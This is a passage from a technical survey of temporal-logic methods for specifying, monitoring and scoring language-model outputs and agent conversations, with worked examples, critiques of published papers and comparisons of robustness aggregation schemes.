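A model that has just lost a correct answer satisfies the formula, while one that still has it violates the formula. The ratio is a fair comparison only when the original model gives the correct answer a high probability. When the original can't answer a question, the ratio sets almost no standard.

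Longer answers loosen the requirement further. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if the compressed model keeps 70% of the original's probability at each token of a five-token answer, it keeps only 17% for the whole answer (0.7⁵), even though every step passes.

A simple absolute version would require the correct token to be more probable than every alternative. Let m(t) be the probability of the correct token minus that of the most probable alternative. The first two rows of the table then fail G(m ≥ 0) and the third passes, whatever the original does. The formula still tests agreement with one reference text, so it would reject a true answer that is worded differently.

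### Testing the same properties directly

The effect of compression on recall, factual accuracy and coherence can also be measured from what a model writes. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) measures it for five Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models and five ways of storing their weights in 8 or 4 bits.

In the recall test, the models had to find facts planted in passages of up to 128,000 tokens. One 4-bit quantization method lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B by 59 percentage points on a multilingual version of the task, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6 points with the same method. In the factual accuracy test, the models wrote biographies, and the 4-bit methods lowered their scores by only 1.3 to 2.1 points on average. In the coherence test, a judge model looked for inconsistencies and other faults in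 short stories. Llama-3.1 8B's score fell by 10% on average across four of the methods, while Qwen-2.5 72B's rose by 0.7%.

These measures also have faults. Most of the drop in the biography scores came from answers that contained no checkable claim, which counted as zero. With one 4-bit method, the share of such answers from Llama-3.1 70B rose from 29% to 52%. The lower scores therefore reflect an increase in answers without checkable claims more than an increase in false claims.

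Still, Mekala and colleagues score each model against the task and then subtract one score from the other, so a reader can see both how good the original was and how much compression changed it. TOGGLE's formulas measure only the change, and no published result links the size of that change to losses like these.

### Absolute formulas over the text

The formulas below illustrate how to state similar requirements without a second model. Each step is a sentence or dialogue turn, and most of the formulas relate one step to another.

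**Adjacent sentences stay related.** Let r be the relatedness of a sentence to the one before it, for example the cosine similarity of vectors that a separate model computes for the two sentences. The simplest requirement is G(r ≥ 0.30), starting at the second sentence. The threshold needs the same calibration as before, against pairs of unrelated sentences.

This version forbids any change of topic. A more tolerant one allows a change if the text then stays on the new topic for three sentences:

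G(r < 0.30 → G[1,3](r ≥ 0.30)).

Suppose a text has seven sentences, and the relatedness of each sentence to the previous one, starting with the second, is 0.62, 0.55, 0.12, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.44. The text scores 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18 on the simple requirement, because the lowest value is 0.12. It scores 0.44 − 0.30 = +0.14 on the tolerant one, because the lowest value in the three sentences after the break is 0.44. If the fifth sentence were also unrelated to the fourth, the text would fail both requirements.

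Neither formula detects repetition. A sentence that repeats the previous one is perfectly related to it, so a text stuck in a loop would get the highest possible score. Adding an upper limit, as in G(r ≥ 0.30 ∧ r ≤ 0.95), catches exact back-to-back repeats but not a loop of two alternating sentences. The formulas also miss slow drift, where every sentence can follow from the last while the ending has nothing to do with the opening. A second signal that measures relatedness to the prompt would detect this.

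**A fact given early is recalled later.** Let g mean that the user gives their name in this turn, q that the user asks for it, and a that the model states it correctly. With X for "at the next step", the requirement is

G(g → G[1,k](q → X a)).

The formula requires that if the user gives a name, any question about it within the next k turns receives the right answer. Changing the window to [k,k] tests recall at exactly k turns, and repeating the check with larger values of k shows the distance at which recall fails. If the user never asks, the formula is true without testing recall, so the evaluation dataset must contain the questions.

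To get a graded score, one can code g and q as +1 or −1 and replace a with the predicate p ≥ 0.5, where p is the probability of the correct name at the point where the model must produce it. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) gives an example in which a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is asked for her name again, and begins to reply "My name is". The model gave "Natasha" a probability of 1.7%, behind "Alex" at 1.9%, so the robustness score would be 0.017 − 0.5 = −0.483.

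When the model was given only the most recent part of the conversation, it assigned "Natasha" a probability of 0.0042%. Including the distant introduction raised that probability about 400 times, but the answer was still wrong. An attention map might well have shown that the model was drawing on the introduction. A model can use distant text without recalling it correctly, and only a test of the output distinguishes the two.

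### Measuring the use of distant context

Whitammer and colleagues also proposed three measures of long-range coherence for ordinary text, where nobody asks a question:

- Long-range repetition is the share of distinct tokens in a document whose first and last occurrences are at least n positions apart.
- Long-dependent token frequency is the share of tokens that the model finds likely with the full context (at least 20%) but unlikely with only the preceding 20 tokens (below 5%).
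- The long-short difference is the average gap between those two probabilities over all tokens.

GPT-2 Large was given the first sentence of each of 5,000 web articles and wrote up to 200 tokens to follow it, and the results were compared with the human articles. The table shows two ways of choosing tokens. Plain sampling follows the model's probabilities, while sampling at a temperature of 0.9 slightly favours the more likely tokens.

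| | Repetition at 50 or more tokens | Long-dependent tokens | Long-short difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, plain sampling | 12.92% | 3.28% | 4.87 points |
| GPT-2 Large, temperature 0.9 | 16.36% | 4.15% | 6.54 points |
| Human text | 15.95% | 4.03% | 6.54 points |

These measures use human writing as the standard, so they aren't reference-relative in TOGGLE's sense, although two of them rely on the model's own probabilities. They are also sensitive to the sampling method. A small change in temperature brings a model close to the human values on all three, so a gap between model and human values doesn't by itself show that the model handles distant context badly.

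Long-range dependency is hard to turn into a useful temporal formula. Let d mean that a token is long-dependent. "Always d" is too strict, since only about 4% of human tokens qualify. A weaker formula could require d at least once in every 100 tokens. If long-dependent tokens were spread at random, a stretch of 100 tokens would contain none about 1.6% of the time in human text and about 3.6% of the time in text from plain sampling. The formula therefore barely separates the two, whereas their average rates of long-dependent tokens separate them easily. An average suits a property about frequency better than an "always" or an "eventually" does.

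### Why "for every claim" needs more than propositions

Consistency naturally requires that a text never contradict a claim it has already made. In the museum passage, let m mean "this sentence claims that the museum opens every day" and n mean "this sentence denies it". The sentence about Mondays then makes the passage violate the LTL formula G(m → G ¬n). The formula would not detect the contradiction in a later sentence that dates the oldest painting to 1780, because each claim needs its own pair of propositions.

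An LTL formula contains a finite list of propositions, fixed before the run. Nobody can list in advance everything a model might claim. The requirement needs a variable x that stands for any claim, and a quantifier, ∀x, meaning "for every x":

G ∀x (claimed(x) → G ¬denied(x)).

This is a formula of first-order temporal logic, which adds variables and quantifiers to the temporal operators. They are needed here because "always" covers every step but not every possible content of a step. The recall formula above is limited in the same way. It works for a name, but extending it to any fact the user gives requires a variable to ensure that the fact recalled is the one given.

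For a recorded text, a program can extract the claims after the run, write one propositional formula for each, and join them with "and". The result gives the right verdict if the extraction and labels are right, but each text then has its own formula. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 10 for 5 claims to 4,950 for 100. Even comparing every pair can miss a contradiction. "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" can't all be true, though any two of them can.

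Another way is to move the quantifier into the labelling function. The proposition c used earlier, "this sentence contradicts an earlier one", does this, and the formula is just G ¬c. The labeller must then store every earlier claim and detect when several of them conflict, so the difficult part of the requirement lies outside the logic.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) gives a related definition without using temporal logic. An output is an ordered list of claims y₁ to yₙ. It is coherently factual if, for every i, the claim yᵢ is deducible from the earlier claims, the question and a set of accepted facts. With one claim per step, this is an "always" formula whose proposition is "this claim is deducible". "For every i" corresponds to G, and the reference to all earlier claims is inside the proposition, as with c.

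The definition requires each claim to be deducible from the earlier claims and the accepted facts, which is stricter than requiring no contradictions. "Most visitors come for the clocks" contradicts nothing in the museum passage, but it can't be deduced from the earlier sentences, so it fails unless the accepted facts support it. This standard suits proofs better than descriptions. The paper notes that if a list of claims is coherently factual, so is any shorter list made by cutting claims from the end. A later claim therefore can't repair a failed one, and a checker can stop at the first failure.

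In a story, a later sentence may deny an earlier one without any inconsistency. "The door was open" and "the door was shut" are compatible if someone has closed the door in between. The requirement should then hold only until the text reports a change:

G ∀x (claimed(x) → (¬denied(x) W changed(x))).

Here W is "weak until", which works like "until" but doesn't require the change to happen. The labeller now has to recognise changes as well as claims and denials, including those the story only implies, such as a draught that stops.

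## True-or-false and probabilistic specifications of conversations and outputs

Many requirements on a conversation concern whether events happened. For example, a bank's assistant either checked a customer's identity before giving out a balance or it did not, and a numerical score would add little. For such requirements, each step of the trace is labelled with the propositions that are true at that step, and the specification is an LTL formula over those propositions.

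### Common patterns

Suppose a bank's assistant has this invented chat, where each step is one message from the customer and the reply:

1. The customer asks about opening hours, and the assistant answers.
2. The customer passes an identity check.
3. The assistant gives the account balance.
4. The customer writes that her brother is now using the chat.
5. The assistant lists the latest payments.
6. The customer asks for a human adviser, and the assistant links to a help page.

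Software engineers reuse a small set of patterns to write requirements on sequences like this. Many of the patterns come from a collection that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published in 1999.

| Pattern | Requirement | Formula | Verdict on the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The assistant never asks for a password (w) | G ¬w | holds |
| Always | Every reply is in the customer's language (l) | G l | holds |
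| Response | A request for a human (q) leads to a transfer (h) | G(q → F h) | fails if the chat ends at step 6 |
| Precedence | The assistant discloses no account details (d) until the customer has passed the identity check (v) | ¬d W v | holds |
| Past-time condition | When the assistant discloses account details, the customer has passed the check and nobody else has taken over (e) since | G(d → (¬e S v)) | fails at step 5 |

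The last formula uses the past-time operator S, "since". The formula ¬e S v is true at a step if v was true at that step or an earlier one and e has been false at every step since. A simpler past-time operator is O, "once", where O v means that v is true now or was true earlier. The precedence requirement can also be written with O, as G(d → O v), which gives the same verdict as ¬d W v on every trace.

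Past-time operators often make a formula shorter and closer to the English, though LTL can state the same requirements without them. Without "since", the last requirement becomes (¬d W v) ∧ G(e → (¬d W v)), which restarts the precedence rule whenever someone takes over the chat.

Rules for agents that use tools often follow the precedence pattern. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of authenticating a user before accessing sensitive data. A checker can only apply such a rule if the trace records both events. If the log never records identity checks, v and O v are false throughout, so G(d → O v) reduces to G ¬d, a ban on disclosing anything.

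*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found this problem in AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of security tests for agents. Their traces mostly lack approvals, timestamps and state changes, so general-purpose temporal rules only flag risky types of action and give the same verdicts as a list of forbidden keywords would.

### A formal checker against a language model as judge

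Alamdari and colleagues built a checker that rewrites the formula after every step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. With ¬d W v, a step with neither d nor v leaves the formula unchanged. If v occurs, the formula becomes "true" and the checker reports that the trace satisfies the original formula. If d occurs first, the formula becomes "false" and the checker reports a violation. Until then, the verdict is "not violated or satisfied yet". One version of the checker restarts the formula after each verdict so it can find repeated violations.

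Under this three-valued verdict, no finite log ever violates the response pattern G(q → F h), because however long a customer has waited for a transfer, it could still happen at the next step. Alamdari and colleagues' example, that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, has the same form, so their checker would never report an unpaid invoice as a violation unless someone added a deadline or declared the log complete.

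In the auditing experiments, language-model agents were told to complete tasks in the three simulated environments described earlier while obeying a list of rules, and the logs were kept. The delivery task had 20 packages and 27 rules, such as "deliver package 2 before package 1", which is a precedence formula. The cooking task had rules with deadlines. An agent that took an item had to examine it at the next step, and it could take the knife only if it cut something within four steps.

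They then compared four ways of finding the violations:

- A language model read the log and the rules in English and judged every action.
- The judge also saw one to three examples of obeying and breaking each rule.
- The judge saw the examples and a correct list of the propositions true at each step.
- A language model only labelled the propositions, and the formal checker applied the formulas.

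The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the true verdicts and reports few false ones. Across 40 runs per method, the formal checker scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they identified the events correctly but made errors in applying the rules that connect those events.

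The evaluation favours the checker, however, because Alamdari and colleagues used the checker's own verdicts with perfect labels as the ground truth. With those labels it would score 100%, so the experiment measures only how much labelling errors lower its score. If a formula misstated its English rule, a judge who applied the English correctly would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the formula. The experiment didn't test translation from English either, since they compiled the delivery rules automatically from a planning language and translated the others by hand.

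A second set of experiments avoided the labelling problem. Each step of a synthetic trace was a sentence about an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, with random values, so a model could not predict what came next. Half the traces satisfied the formula, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple formula, F(A ∧ X F B), is true when A happens at some point and B happens at some later step. The complex formula was a branching tree of such sequences with 16 possible routes.

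With the simple formula, smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models stayed accurate on the simple formula but declined similarly on the complex one. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step described more things. A program given the correct labels makes no mistakes on any of these traces. The models had no tools, and a judge that could write and run a short program might do much better.

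Alamdari and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the rule mattered. They stated each of seven patterns in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. No version reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

That is surprising for at least one of the patterns. Its loose version, "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears," leaves open whether a circle must appear at all, whereas the precise version and the formula require one. A judge given the loose wording could reasonably reach the wrong verdict on a trace with a square, no fox and no circle. If removing the ambiguity doesn't reliably help, most of the errors probably come from mistakes in following the sequence, not from misreading the rule.

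### Checking a conversation while it runs

Past-time formulas suit live checking because their verdict at each step depends only on what has already happened. For ¬e S v, a program needs a single stored value from the previous step. The formula is true now if v is true now, or if e is false now and the formula was true one step ago. In the bank chat, this gives:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
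| v (check passed) | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| e (someone else takes over) | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| ¬e S v | false | true | true | false | false | false |
| d (details disclosed) | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| d → (¬e S v) | true | true | true | true | false | true |

The memory required does not grow with the length of the chat. The program can also block the disclosure at step 5 if it labels each reply before the customer sees it.

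In July 2026, Cohen, Havelund and colleagues presented TemporalGuard, a checker of this kind for conversations. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, TemporalGuard treats a conversation as a trace, turns the messages into propositions and checks safety policies written in past-time LTL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as enforcing constraints on the conversation up to the current point.

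*SoK* gives two requirements that past-time LTL can express. The system must never fail silently in crisis mode, and an alarm must sound within k steps when the system's behaviour drifts. A past-time formula checks the second requirement k steps after drift begins, by requiring that an alarm has sounded since then.

The survey's example of a requirement that does not fit past-time LTL is a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because past-time LTL has no operator for counting. For a small fixed window, an engineer can write out every forbidden combination. "At most 2 false alarms in any 10 steps" means that no 3 of the 10 steps are all false alarms, which takes 120 combinations. "At most 5 in any 100 steps" takes about 1.2 billion. A cleverer encoding would be shorter, but a limit on the rate over a whole conversation of unlimited length has no LTL encoding. *SoK* recommends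 logics or monitoring languages that support counting and arithmetic.

### Checking a tree of possible outputs

The checks so far apply to one run. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, instead ask how likely a model's continuation of a prompt is to have some property. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a temporal logic whose formulas express probabilities. For example, P(F φ) is the probability of reaching a point where φ is true.

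Their program starts from a short text and obtains the model's next-token distribution. It keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has kept k of them. It then appends each kept token to the text separately and repeats the process on each longer text, up to L new tokens. The result is a tree of texts with a probability on every branch.

The tree is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is the whole text so far and therefore contains the history. The probabilities out of a state must add up to 1, so the program assigns the probability of discarded tokens to an end state where generation stops. A separate measure scores each text, for example by its sentiment or its balance of male and female words. A standard model checker computes the answer to the query.

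In an invented example, the text is "The player won because", α is 0.8, L is 2, and the query is the probability that a male word appears. The model gives "he" a probability of 0.50, "of" 0.20 and "the" 0.12, so the program keeps these three words and discards the rest, which have a total probability of 0.18. After "of" it keeps "his" at 0.40 and "a" at 0.40, and after "the" it keeps two neutral words with a total probability of 0.80. The query returns 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.58.

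The discarded texts could also contain male words. Their probability is 0.18 at the first token and (0.20 + 0.12) × 0.20 = 0.064 at the second. The text after "he" doesn't matter, because that branch has already reached the event. The true probability therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.824. For any "eventually" query, the result is a lower limit, and adding the discarded probability gives an upper limit.

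Gross and colleagues do not report the total probability they discarded. If k never cuts the list of tokens short, each step keeps at least α, so the tree keeps at least α to the power L, shown in the last column below. The actual share could be higher, because the last token kept at each step usually takes the total past α, or lower, where k did cut the list short.

| Start of text | Event | Result | Share kept, at least |
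|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Male-leaning text within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B 3.65%, Genstruct-7B 2.24%, Gemma-2B 0.20%, Llama-2-7B 0.03% | 33% |
| "The player won because" | Female-leaning text within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B 0.30%, Genstruct-7B 0.11%, Gemma-2B 0.01%, Llama-2-7B 0.00% | 33% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Close match to the novel after 5 tokens | Gemma-7B 33%, Gemma-2B 6% | 59% |
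| "The exam was" | Positive text within 4 tokens | Gemma-7B 10%, Llama-2-7B 1% | 66% |
| "The exam was" | Negative text within 4 tokens | Gemma-7B 0.03%, Llama-2-7B 0.3% | 66% |
| "Our story" | Readable text at every step for 10 tokens | Gemma-2B 1.58%, Llama-2-7B 0.00% | 0.6% |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the four models in the first two rows lean male. That conclusion is exact for the outputs within the trees. But Mistral's results differ by only 3.35 percentage points, and up to 67% of its probability may lie outside the tree, so the calculation doesn't prove that Mistral as a whole leans male.

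The conclusion about the novel is safer, even though the possible ranges for the two Gemma models overlap (33–74% and 6–47%). A model that has memorised a passage gives the passage's next word a high probability, so the discarded texts should include few close matches.

The readability result is the weakest. Discarded text apparently counts as unreadable, since Llama's result is zero. A model that spreads its probability over more tokens may then score lower because the tree keeps less of that probability. Gross and colleagues found that Llama spreads its probability more widely than Gemma, so the difference of 1.58 points may have little to do with readability. They also state that Llama's text about the exam was mostly negative, but in their figures positive text is about three times as likely as negative text.

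One test on Gemma-2B varied the cut-offs over two tokens. With α at 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the probability of male-leaning text from 0.4% to 0.5% and the number of states from 499 to 9,637. The calculated probabilities of rare events are sensitive to the cut-off, and a wider one takes a lot of computation. Mistral's tree for male-leaning text had about 255,000 states for five tokens, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

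Plain sampling would often be a better choice. A thousand random continuations of five tokens would estimate a probability of 3.65% to within about 1.2 points, with 95% confidence, without excluding any part of the distribution. The tree has an advantage when the event is too rare to appear in a sample but still follows from fairly likely tokens. It also gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability rather than an estimate.

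A Markov chain can also be learned from an agent's recorded traces. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this and uses the chain to estimate the probability that the current run will reach an unsafe state. This avoids enumerating the huge number of possible texts, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the current run differs from the recorded ones.

### Robust LTL

A true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish an assistant that once replied in the wrong language from one that always does. STL's numerical score makes such distinctions only if there is a quantity to measure. Tabuada and Neider proposed an intermediate option in 2016, robust LTL, which uses ordinary propositions but has five truth values. For "always p", they are:

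| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p fails, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The four digits are the ordinary truth values of G p, F G p, G F p and F p, each formula weaker than the one before.

The grades are most useful in conditional requirements, such as "if the customer always writes in English, the assistant always replies in English". In ordinary LTL, one French message from the customer makes the condition false, so the assistant may reply in any language from then on without violating the formula. In robust LTL, the implication has the top value if the conclusion's value is at least as high as the condition's, and otherwise it takes the conclusion's value. If the customer uses another language only a few times,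 the assistant may also do so a few times, but it must not keep doing so forever.

These distinctions depend on infinite traces. On a finished chat, F G p and G F p both mean that p holds at the last step, so the two middle digits are always equal and the value 0011 cannot occur. The remaining values can also be misleading. A chat of 100 replies gets 0111 if only the last reply is in the right language, but 0001 if only the last is in the wrong language. For recorded chats, the share of failing replies is a better measure.

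Robust LTL is more informative than ordinary LTL while a chat is still running. After some correct replies and one in the wrong language, the first digit is fixed at 0, the last is fixed at 1, and the middle two are still open. In ordinary LTL, "always p" becomes false at the first failure and stays false whatever follows.

### From an English requirement to a formula

Translating a requirement into temporal logic involves choosing the propositions, finding the pattern that connects them, and settling what the English leaves open, such as whether "until" requires the second event to happen. Language models can do much of this. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had a model translate English into past-time LTL and then write the monitoring program, prompting it to check its work along the way. *LTLGUARD* (2026) adds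 automatic syntax correction and a search for logical conflicts between the formulas, though this search cannot detect a wrong formula that is consistent with the others.

Nikolaou and colleagues measured how often translation fails. Their program checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. It uses computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that also covers the different branches a plan may take. They asked four models to write CTL formulas for the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and counted a formula as valid if it had correct syntax and used only names from the supplied list.

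| Method | Invalid formulas | Tasks with no invalid formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 473 of 655 (72%) | 12 of 97 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38 of 612 (6%) | 79 of 97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 494 (0.2%) | 96 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 554 (0.5%) | 94 of 97 |
| Haiku 4.5 with fixed patterns | 0 of 182 | 97 of 97 |

In the last row, the model chooses a type of requirement from a fixed list and names the actions involved, and ordinary code then produces the formula.

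A valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the actions that the fixed-pattern method identified as required with those in known solutions. The two sets matched exactly on 85 of the 97 tasks, and on 88 if conditional actions counted as correct. The method therefore got the required actions wrong on at least 9% of the tasks, even though all its formulas were valid. This test covers only which actions a task requires, not their order.

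A further test did cover temporal patterns. In all 20 cases, the method's formulas matched handwritten ones, accepted a correct plan and rejected a faulty one. However, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote the cases themselves, and even if the cases were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

An extracted formula can match a handwritten one even if neither captures the request. One AgentDojo task asks an agent to look at recent bank transactions and change the password if any are suspicious. The extracted formula requires only that a password change remain possible after the agent looks at the transactions, so an agent that finds a suspicious transaction and does nothing can satisfy it.

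Their introductory example also loses part of its requirement. The English policy is that an incident ticket must exist at every step, and someone must resolve or escalate it before the agent finishes. Their formula is "always, if a ticket is open, it is eventually closed". It omits escalation, and a plan that never opens a ticket satisfies it. Running the formula on a trace without a ticket would have exposed the second mistake.

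## Computing robustness over an evaluation dataset

One formula and one trace give one robustness score. An evaluation usually involves many prompts and several formulas, so the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the scores. Khalil and Hoque get from prompts to a single number in five steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt in the dataset.
2. At each token, record the quantities that the formulas test.
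3. Compute the robustness score of every trace for every formula.
4. For each formula, take the lowest score over all prompts.
5. Take the lowest of these results over all formulas.

With ρ(φᵢ, d) for the score of formula φᵢ on the trace from prompt d, the result is

minᵢ min_d ρ(φᵢ, d).

Steps 4 and 5 are choices, and a different choice can reverse a comparison between two models.

### Combining scores over prompts

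Suppose two models answer the same five prompts, and we score their answers with the same formula. Model A scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01, and Model B scores 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.24 and −0.03.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.01 | −0.03 | A |
| Satisfaction rate | 100% | 80% | A |
| Mean | 0.024 | 0.176 | B |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.22 | B |
| Average of the worst two | 0.015 | 0.085 | B |

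A has the better worst case and satisfaction rate because B fails once. B has the higher mean because it passes four times by wide margins and fails only narrowly. Choosing B is wrong if the model must never contradict itself, but reasonable if the threshold was a guess.

The median is a quantile, a value with a given share of the scores below it. A quantile doesn't depend on how far below it those scores fall, so B's median would still be 0.22 if its failure were −0.70 instead of −0.03. A tail average, the mean of the lowest scores, reflects their size, but the result depends on how much of the tail it includes. Averaging the worst 20% of prompts gives the worst case here and ranks A higher, while averaging the worst 40% ranks B higher. The ranking changes at about 24%.

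Measurement errors also affect the comparison. Suppose the recorded quantity may be wrong by up to 0.05 at any step, and the formula is an "always at least" requirement. All of A's scores are below 0.05, so A may really have failed on all five prompts. B certainly passed on four, and its one failure may be a measurement error. A's true satisfaction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, while B's is at least 80%.

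An evaluator who knows the size of the measurement error can report a second satisfaction rate that counts only passes whose margin exceeds that error. Khalil and Hoque's method allows this by including a minimum acceptable score for each formula, but they set all four minimums to zero.

### Combining scores over properties

The worst-case robustness is the same whether one takes the minimum over prompts or over formulas first. Joining the formulas with "and" and scoring the combined formula also gives the same result. The rate at which all the formulas hold together can't be calculated from their individual satisfaction rates, so the evaluator has to count the prompts on which they all hold. For example, if each of four formulas holds on 95% of the prompts, all four hold together on between 80% and 95% of them, depending on whether the failures fall on the same prompts.

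A minimum over formulas also compares numbers on different scales. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose position must exceed 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and whose battery must exceed 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6, the combined score is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes this "scale problem" in automatic searches for inputs that violate a requirement, where a quantity with large values, such as engine revolutions, can mask the contribution of one with small values, such as speed.

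The usual remedy is normalisation. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing signals and thresholds by known operating limits, so that every predicate compares numbers without units. This can change which model looks better, but it cannot turn a pass into a failure, because dividing a margin by a positive number keeps its sign.

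In TOGGLE, for instance, an exact copy of a model scores 0.25 for sequential coherence and 0.30 for contextual consistency, so one could divide each score by that value:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Minimum | Minimum after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| Model Y | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.18 |

Y has the higher raw minimum, but X has the higher normalised minimum. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a similar effect with its own 0-to-1 scaling, where a trace with a lower scaled score may not be closer to a violation in absolute terms. Neither scale is the true one, so it is safer to report each property's score separately and combine only the verdicts.

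Khalil and Hoque also calculate an average, which they use to choose among compressed models that pass. For each prompt and property, they compare a measurement of the compressed model with the same measurement of the original and convert the result into a preservation score between 0 and 1. They average these scores over prompts, then over properties. An average of 95% over four properties could mean 100% on three and 80% on the fourth.

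Khalil and Hoque's formula for coherence also has a problem. For the other three properties, the preservation score is the compressed model's measurement divided by the original's, with a maximum of 1. For coherence, it is 1 minus this ratio, with a minimum of 0. An exact copy has a ratio of 1, so it would score 0 for any measurement above zero. If the measurement is the divergence from the original, the original's own value is 0, and dividing by a number close to zero gives almost any compressed model a score of 0. They nevertheless report 98–99% preservation on all four properties for their most lightly compressed GPT-2, so they presumably used a different formula from the one they published.

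### When one step decides the score

The score for an "always" formula is the lowest margin at any step, so the other steps don't affect it. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, compares two robots that must stay at least 1.0 from an obstacle. One stays at 1.01 throughout and the other stays at 5.0 except for a single step at 1.01, so both score 0.01.

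Mehdipour and colleagues propose replacing the minimum with averages. They first rescale all signals so that margins lie between −1 and 1. For "always" over N steps with margins a₁ to a_N, their score is

((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)…(1 + a_N))^(1/N) − 1

if every margin is positive. Otherwise, it is the sum of the negative margins divided by N. They call it arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness. Here are four short traces:

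| Margins | Usual score | AGM score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.01, 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.30, 0.30, −0.04, 0.30 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| −0.01, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The two scores always have the same sign, so the verdict is the same with either, and the AGM score separates the first two traces as intended. But the AGM score is no longer a safety margin, because lowering a single value by 0.05 turns the second trace into the third and drops the score from 0.22 to −0.01.

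A disturbance smaller than a positive AGM score can change the verdict, although Mehdipour and colleagues write that it cannot. In one of their examples, a signal must always stay above a limit. Its AGM score is 0.41, but its lowest margin is 0.1, so a drop of 0.2 at that step would violate the requirement.

The claim does hold for a simple "eventually" requirement, because the AGM score there averages the positive margins, so it cannot exceed the largest one. Their disturbance experiment used requirements of this kind. They planned routes for a simulated robot, added random noise to the controls and ran 100 simulations. Plans that maximised the AGM score failed 41% of the time, compared with 58% for plans that maximised a smoothed version of the usual score.

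In the last two rows of the table, one clear violation gets the same AGM score as four slight ones, which is another drawback. In a 100-step trace, that single violation of −0.04 would score only −0.0004.

Smoothed scores have a different purpose. A minimum responds only to the lowest value, which makes it hard for an optimisation program to work out how to improve a plan. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) replaces the minimum of m values with

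−(1/k) log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·a_m)),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. The result is never above the true minimum and never more than log(m)/k below it.

That error is tolerable for a robot plan with a dozen steps, but large for a text with hundreds of tokens. Mehdipour and colleagues use k = 10 in one of their comparisons. At that setting, the error can reach 0.62 for 512 tokens. An exact copy of a model has a coherence margin of 0.25 at every token under TOGGLE's formula, so its smoothed score would be −0.37. Keeping the error below 0.01 would require k above 620.

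*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smooth score "sound" if a positive value guarantees that the true score is positive, and "reverse-sound" if a negative value guarantees that the true score is negative. The 2020 measure is sound because it also underestimates maximums, but the exact copy shows that it isn't reverse-sound. An older version overestimates maximums and isn't sound either, a drawback that *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) also points out.

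Scoring a finished model doesn't require a smooth function, so an evaluator can compute the exact minimum. The evaluator can also report what the minimum leaves out, such as the position of the lowest step, the share of steps below the threshold and the average margin, without changing the meaning of the score.

### Longer traces and larger datasets

Adding steps to an "always" requirement can lower its score but never raise it. Suppose each step independently has a 99.9% chance of passing. The chance that a whole trace passes is then 0.999 to the power of its length:

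| Steps | Chance that every step passes |
|---|---|
| 128 | 88% |
| 512 | 60% |
| 2,048 | 13% |

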